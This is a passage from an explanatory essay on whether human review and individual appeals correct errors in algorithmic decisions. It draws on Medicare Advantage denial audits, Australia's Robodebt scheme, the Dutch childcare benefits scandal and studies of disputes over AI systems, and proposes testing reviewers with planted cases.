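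To learn how often denials are wrong, somebody has to check a random sample of them. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the HHS inspector general, examined a sample of 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 of the largest insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed the case files, and doctors examined the medical records in some of them. The report estimated that 13% of denials were for requests that met Medicare's rules. Some insurers had applied stricter criteria than Medicare's, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Others had asked for more documentation when the records already in the file were sufficient.

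In 2018, the year before the audit, Medicare Advantage insurers denied about 1.5 million requests and reversed 86,193 of those denials on appeal. If 13% of that year's denials were also wrong, there were about 195,000 mistakes, and appeals corrected at most 44% of them. The true share was probably lower, since reviewers sometimes reverse sound decisions and some reversals depended on documents missing from the original file. This estimate is rough, because one week at 15 insurers may not represent the whole previous year, but it is still a better measure of how well appeals work than an overturn rate.

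### What makes a review more accurate?

A reviewer can't correct a mistake without the authority to change the result, but that authority isn't enough. The bail judges could overrule the algorithm whenever they liked, and most of them made its decisions worse.

Letting people submit new evidence has good indirect support. The best bail judges seem to have succeeded by using relevant facts that the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues also cite a study of radiologists in which AI predictions improved diagnoses on average only when the doctors also received contextual information. But the weaker judges also had extra facts and used them badly. A lender should probably therefore tell reviewers which kinds of evidence predict repayment and have them verify documents before relying on them. Software could instead verify the documents while people weigh unusual circumstances, which would fit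 Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that results were better when people and AI divided the work.

Reviewers may also judge better if they form their own view before seeing the machine's answer. Green cites experiments in which asking people for a preliminary decision improved their use of an algorithm's advice. But in He and colleagues' loan experiment, participants decided alone before seeing the AI's advice, and many still gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong. To guard against this, a lender could record the reviewer's first answer and send the case to a colleague if the reviewer changes that answer after seeing the score.

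Hiding the outcome from the reviewer is harder, because an objection to a refusal reveals that the application was refused. The lender could ask her to assess the file and the new evidence as if they were a new application, and mix in some applications that the model approved. Nobody seems to have tested whether this makes reviewers of contested decisions more accurate.

Independence plausibly makes review better at correcting mistakes, but the evidence is suggestive at best. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The other two markets have no such automatic step, and insurers there overturned fewer denials in 2025. According to KFF, HHS OIG has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers examine appeals more closely. If so, an independent reviewer can affect many cases it never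 hears. But the markets cover different people and treatments, and UnitedHealth overturned 81% of appealed denials in Medicaid without automatic outside review. A higher overturn rate also doesn't prove that more of the results are correct.

Having more time may also help reviewers catch mistakes. A reviewer with four minutes can hardly telephone a creditor, and the insurers' auditors found payment denials that happened because someone had overlooked a document. But none of these studies varied how much time reviewers had. More time may do little for someone who spends it reading a persuasive explanation from the system under review, as the GPT-4 chatbot users in He and colleagues' experiment did.

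Many organisations ask staff to write down their reasons for overruling an algorithm, and some also require a supervisor's approval. Green lists both practices as worth evaluating, so their value is still uncertain. They could easily backfire if the reviewer has to write a page to reverse a refusal but only tick a box to uphold it, because this gives her another reason to uphold it, on top of the protection from blame that Albright describes. Requiring reasons for both outcomes would avoid this. It would also leave a record that others could check, even if writing reasons did not make her more accurate.

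Even with all these measures, the lender would not know whether its reviewers are any good. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, proposed that the EU's AI Act should require tests of whether human oversight works in practice and whether feedback improves it. If tests showed that human oversight failed, nobody should rely on it to prevent harm. Green also wants agencies to test oversight experimentally before they adopt an algorithm, and to keep monitoring it afterwards.

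The natural way to test a review of objections is to plant cases with known answers among the real ones. A lender could copy an old file, mark a settled debt as open, and attach a letter from the creditor confirming the settlement. It should also plant sound refusals with moving but irrelevant letters, because a reviewer who reversed every refusal would catch all the planted mistakes. Planted cases help because the right answer in real ones is often unknown, since the lender never learns whether most of the people it refused would have repaid.

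The test needs many cases. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted mistakes, her true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. If she catches 160 of 200, the range narrows to 74% to 85%. Even with an average of about 600 real cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues could rarely say with confidence whether a particular judge was better than the algorithm. A small lender would have to pool the results of all its reviewers to get enough cases.

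It could then use the planted cases to test which of the other measures work. It might give some reviewers ten minutes per case and others half an hour, or hide the score from half of them, then count the mistakes each group corrects and the new ones it makes.

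## Can individual appeals put right a faulty system?

Suppose the loan applicant's settled debt stayed on her file because the lender's software failed to load one creditor's updates, and the same fault led the lender to refuse 499 other people. She appeals, a reviewer reads the creditor's letter, and she gets her loan. The other 499 are still refused unless they appeal too or the lender looks for the cause of the error.

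### Why so few people appeal

Some of the 499 won't appeal because they don't know anything went wrong. They may not even know the decision to refuse them was automated. From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when computer programs use personal information to make significant decisions. But this covers the use of such programs and not how they work, as Carney (2026) points out in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*.

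Others suspect a mistake but don't have the time or money to pursue it. Researchers call the time, effort and stress of dealing with an agency "administrative burden". An appeal can mean unpaid time off work, forms in a second language, or a lawyer's fee. This burden is heaviest for people with little money and little experience of dealing with officials. Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) consider people in this position in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, a paper about algorithmic decisions in public services. Someone who relies on an agency for next month's rent may also fear that its staff will hold a complaint against her.

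It is especially hard to prove that something did not happen. The loan applicant has a letter showing that she paid, but a person accused of earning money in a particular fortnight six years ago may have nothing to send, because employers don't issue payslips for periods when someone didn't work.

### Robodebt

Many Australians on benefits have to report what they earn each fortnight. Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2020, instead averaged the income that employers had reported to the tax office. A student who earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then nothing while on benefits in the second half, would seem to have earned A$500 every fortnight and so to have hidden A$6,500.

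Kyrou (2024), the judge who headed the tribunal that heard Robodebt appeals, describes in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* how the government checked for overpayments before the scheme. It compared tax and benefit records, and compliance officers then examined the files most likely to show an overpayment, often asking the claimant and the employer for more information. Robodebt removed this review, and in most cases the process ran online without human involvement. The department gave claimants an income figure and required them to disprove it. If they didn't reply, it assumed they owed the money. It also assumed the overpayment was their fault and added a 10% fee. According to Carney, officers had calculated about 20,000 debts a year, while the automated scheme produced 20,000 a week.

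Officials were still responsible for much of what happened. The government launched the scheme even though departmental lawyers had advised in December 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law. The earliest version listed by Services Australia, the agency that runs benefits, was manual. Staff also answered queries and reviewed objections.

People who wanted to contest a debt struggled to find out how it had arisen. Community Legal Centres Australia, in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, describes letters that did not explain this and, for some periods, gave no telephone number. The official inquiry heard that staff had refused to review debts without payslips or bank statements, even though the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to a summary of the inquiry's report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.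 Claimants also had to go through two internal reviews before they could reach the tribunal, and the department often delayed or refused to make the formal decision they needed before they could appeal. Carney calculates that only one in 2,000 of the debts reached external review.

In most of the cases that reached it, the tribunal doubted the department's figures. Kyrou counts 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned averaging and about 114 that accepted it. That total implies that closer to one debt in 1,500 reached the tribunal, which is still very few. Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that the method was unlawful and did so four more times that year, according to The Canberra Times.

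These rulings changed almost nothing for anyone else. The tribunal heard the cases in private and did not publish its decisions. The department did not appeal, and in later cases it did not tell the tribunal about the earlier rulings. It went on averaging because some tribunal members had accepted the method. In May 2018 an internal recommendation opposed one appeal on the grounds that appealing would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

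It took a test case, *Amato v Commonwealth*, to end Robodebt. The Federal Court found the method unlawful in November 2019, and the government closed the scheme in June 2020. By then, Carney reports, it had raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. It had wrongly collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). In June 2026, nine years after Carney's first ruling, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation.

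### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays parents an allowance towards childcare, and parents pay the rest. For about a decade, until 2019, the tax authority treated small errors as grounds for taking back the whole allowance. *Unprecedented injustice* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, found that a missing signature could cost a parent a full year's allowance, even though she had already spent it on childcare. A parent who had received €10,000 and underpaid her own share by €200 could owe all €10,000. If officials suspected malice or gross negligence, they also refused her a personal repayment plan.

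From 2013, a risk model trained on past correct and incorrect applications chose some of the people to investigate by flagging suspicious applications, which officials then checked by hand. The inquiry's remit did not cover the use of nationality in risk profiles, but its report cites the Dutch data protection authority's finding that the model used nationality in a discriminatory way from at least March 2016 to October 2018.

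Officials also made sweeping assumptions without using any model. When they suspected a childcare provider of fraud, they could stop payments to all the parents who used it before investigating any of them individually. They assumed about 80% of the parents were in the wrong, but the inquiry found no evidence for that figure. In 2015 senior officials noted that politicians should discuss the effect on the other 20%. The item stayed on their action list for a long time and then disappeared.

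Parents sent in documents, lodged objections and went to court. The tax authority explained its decisions poorly and was slow to handle objections, and the people who considered them were not independent of the original assessor. Staff also tended to presume that parents were dishonest. The courts should have protected parents better, but the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted demands for full repayment until October 2019. No law explicitly required full repayment, and the state's own lawyer had advised in 2009 that officials could reclaim less. A judge who believes the rule requires full repayment will uphold the demand, however carefully she reads the file.

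| Step | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to investigate | Software compared tax and benefit records | A risk model selected applications; officials also targeted whole groups |
| Checking the case | Usually nobody | Officials, by hand |
| Setting the debt | Software, using averaged income | The tax authority, under a rule its officials had chosen |
| Hearing objections | Officials, then a tribunal | Officials, then the courts |

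Compliance officers in Australia used to ask employers what people had earned, so bringing them back would probably have prevented many of the false debts. More manual checks would have done little to help the Dutch parents as long as the staff doing the checks expected to find fraud.

The harsh treatment ended slowly. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families, but officials and ministers saw it as an isolated case. Under growing pressure from parliament, ministers decided in early October 2019 to work out a system of proportionate repayments, and two weeks later the Council of State stopped supporting the old approach. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021.

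Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) says that the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents and that social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) puts the number of children removed at 3,104. Neither figure shows how many would have stayed at home if the tax authority had not pursued their parents. But the pressure on families could be extreme. One couple had to repay €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned, and the authorities later took their two daughters into care.

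### When people challenge the system itself

In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) examined 43 disputes in which people made specific demands of an organisation that built, used or governed AI. They gathered 87 candidates by searching a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest" and "lawsuit", and by adding cases from press reports and two earlier studies. They then screened these until further cases added nothing new to their categories. The 43 include the Dutch scandal and the A-level grades, but not Robodebt. They also include disputes about copyright, military contracts and a data centre.

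People directly affected by the AI took part in 26 of the disputes but acted alone in only two. Public-interest groups took part in 31, and unions, professional bodies and regulators joined many of the others. One person can rarely pay for the lawyers and experts needed to challenge a whole system, so it makes sense that most had help. But disputes with an organised group behind them are also more likely to reach the news.

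Organisations usually resisted. Their most common response, in 20 cases, was to defend the algorithm as accurate, efficient or good for the public. Others denied responsibility, played down the harm, kept information secret, limited who could bring a challenge, or made small concessions and delayed the rest. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Idaho claimed that its formula for setting Medicaid budgets was a trade secret.

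Arkansas used individual concessions to protect a faulty system. In 2016 its algorithm sharply cut home care for nearly half of recipients. The state made exceptions for individual plaintiffs but resisted an audit or a change that would have helped everyone. It also argued that people had to exhaust its internal appeals before going to court, but the state's Supreme Court rejected that argument. Arkansas replaced the algorithm in 2019 after losing in court, and agreed in 2023 to pay damages and explain future cuts in detail.

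In Pi and colleagues' list of 43 disputes, organisations abandoned the system in 16 and repaired it in another five. The cases closest to the loan applicant's are the 15 about bias and the allocation of benefits, jobs, grades and the like. Organisations abandoned or repaired the system in 11 of those. Only seven of the 43 disputes ended with compensation or restitution for the people affected.

Protest almost certainly works less often than these figures suggest. The researchers relied on public sources, and acknowledge that quieter disputes are less likely to appear in them. The two earlier studies also looked at decisions to discontinue algorithms, so they were bound to supply cases that challengers had won. And the researchers count some incomplete victories as abandonment. Idaho, for example, agreed in 2017 to replace its budget tool, but a court held the state in contempt in March 2025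 for failing to do so, and the work was still unfinished in 2026. The study is better evidence of how organisations resist challenges than of how often challengers succeed.

### Remedies that reach people who never appealed

The lender could look for everyone affected by the missing updates and reopen their applications. This is the most direct remedy for the other 499, because they wouldn't have to know about the fault or prove anything. But automatic reopening depends on good records. Australia's benefits agency had not labelled its Robodebt cases, so staff looking for the ones that had reached the tribunal had to search files by hand for suspiciously steady earnings.

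The organisation must also be willing to reopen decisions, or have a duty to do so. After the tribunal ruled in 2024 that Australia had apparently allocated a claimant's earnings to the wrong fortnights, the government paused recovery of similar debts. According to Carney, the British government faced comparable findings about Universal Credit, its main working-age benefit, but decided that rebuilding the system would cost too much.

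A single ruling in a test case can decide a legal question for everyone, as *Amato* did for Robodebt. But an organisation that expects to lose can settle with the person who sued and carry on as before. Test cases can also entrench a bad rule. The Dutch tax authority wanted the courts to confirm its policy of full repayment. After the Council of State let the policy stand in 2012, officials told their minister that they had no legal alternative.

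In a class action, many people sue together and share the cost. This helps with the problem Citron identified, that a court may think it too expensive to have an expert decipher a whole system for one claimant. Robodebt's victims won compensation this way. Collective action can also change how an organisation uses a system. Teachers in Houston and their union sued over an evaluation algorithm that the school district would not let them inspect. In 2017 the district agreed not to use the algorithm's scores to dismiss teachers who had no way to challenge them. But people with the same complaint have to find one another first, which is difficult if each thinks the mistake happened only to them.

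Audits don't depend on anyone complaining, and they can find faults before a system harms people. When Missouri published a new algorithm for deciding who qualified for Medicaid services, legal aid groups and auditors found errors, and the state delayed its introduction. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that Australia consider a body to audit automated decisions, and that agencies make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Secrecy could still hinder audits, because the government has refused to end the automatic exemption of cabinet documents from freedom of information requests. Carney warns that those documents could contain crucial details of a future scheme.

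Another remedy is to make the decision-maker prove its case. An average is not reliable evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight, so most Robodebt claims would have failed if the department had needed evidence for each one. However, agencies would miss some real overpayments when old records no longer exist. This rule would have helped less for the Dutch parents who really had forgotten a signature. They needed a law that kept the penalty in proportion to the mistake, or a hardship clause. The government rejected such a clause when it designed the system because exceptions would slow the processing of so many payments.

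For a loan, the burden of proof should probably depend on what is in dispute. It seems fair to expect the lender to confirm that a debt is still outstanding before refusing an applicant because of it, but the lender can't prove that the applicant would have defaulted.

### What individual appeals can add

All of these remedies can be slow. The A-level algorithm lasted only days after the results came out, but Pi and colleagues found such quick victories in cases where the harm was obvious, it was clear who was responsible and a cheap alternative was available. Most people can't wait nine years for a benefit or a loan. By early 2024, long after the Dutch government had admitted fault, only 30 of the 722 families who had asked for help over children in care had won extended visiting rights.

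A remedy for the whole system may also leave the individual unheard. A class action might pay someone according to a formula without anyone asking how a false debt affected her. An organisation can also replace a bad algorithm but leave its old decisions in place. Individual appeals are therefore still necessary even when a better remedy is coming, and they work better if the person isn't losing money in the meantime. The Royal Commission recommended that the benefits agency should not collect a debt while someone is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows it.

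Appeals can also reveal the faults that wider remedies need to correct. By 2017 the Australian tribunal had made rulings that could have exposed Robodebt, but they stayed unpublished, and nobody told the head of the department, who had a legal duty to take them into account. The tribunal that replaced it must publish decisions with significant legal or policy implications, and its president must report systemic problems to ministers. A senior panel can also issue rulings that other members have to consider. Kyrou thinks these powers would probably have led the tribunal to confront Robodebt no later than March 2017, though he concedes the department could have avoided a ruling from the panel by offering to settle.

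Carney is less confident, because a tribunal can't spot a problem that hardly anyone brings to it, and nothing guarantees that a department will fix what the tribunal reports. The first problem reported under the new powers was the 2024 ruling on earnings, and the council responsible for investigating such problems declined to open an inquiry.

A lender could do something similar on a smaller scale by recording the cause of every mistake an appeal uncovers. Suppose 60 people appeal successfully, and 30 of them had a settled debt with the same creditor. If only 5% of all applicants have borrowed from that creditor, the lender would expect about three such cases by chance, so it should check how it receives the creditor's updates. The lender could still miss a fault that mainly affects people who don't appeal, such as those who can't read its letters. To find those faults, it would also have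 to check a random sample of uncontested refusals.
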